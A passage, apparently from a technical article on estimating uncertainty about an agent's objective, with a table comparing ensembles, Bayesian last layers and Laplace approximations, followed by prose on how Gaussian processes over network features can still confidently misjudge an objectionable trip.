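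| Single network | Every function but the trained one | Whatever its architecture and pretraining make easy | None |
| Ensemble | Functions that no member learned | The same, with some variation between members | Small if the members extrapolate alike |
| Bayesian last layer | Objectives that need new features | Small weights on existing features | Depends on the existing features |
| Laplace approximation | Functions far from the trained one | Small changes to the trained weights | Depends on the network's sensitivity to its weights |

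None of these methods has an error bound proportional to the length of the true objective. The Gaussian process comes closest to keeping an agent unsure where it has no data, and the networks come closest to covering motives that nobody listed. Putting a Gaussian process on top of a network's features combines the two, but the model then measures unfamiliarity only by distance in those features. If the network represents an objectionable trip as ordinary because it never learned features that capture what is wrong with it, the model will score the trip confidently.
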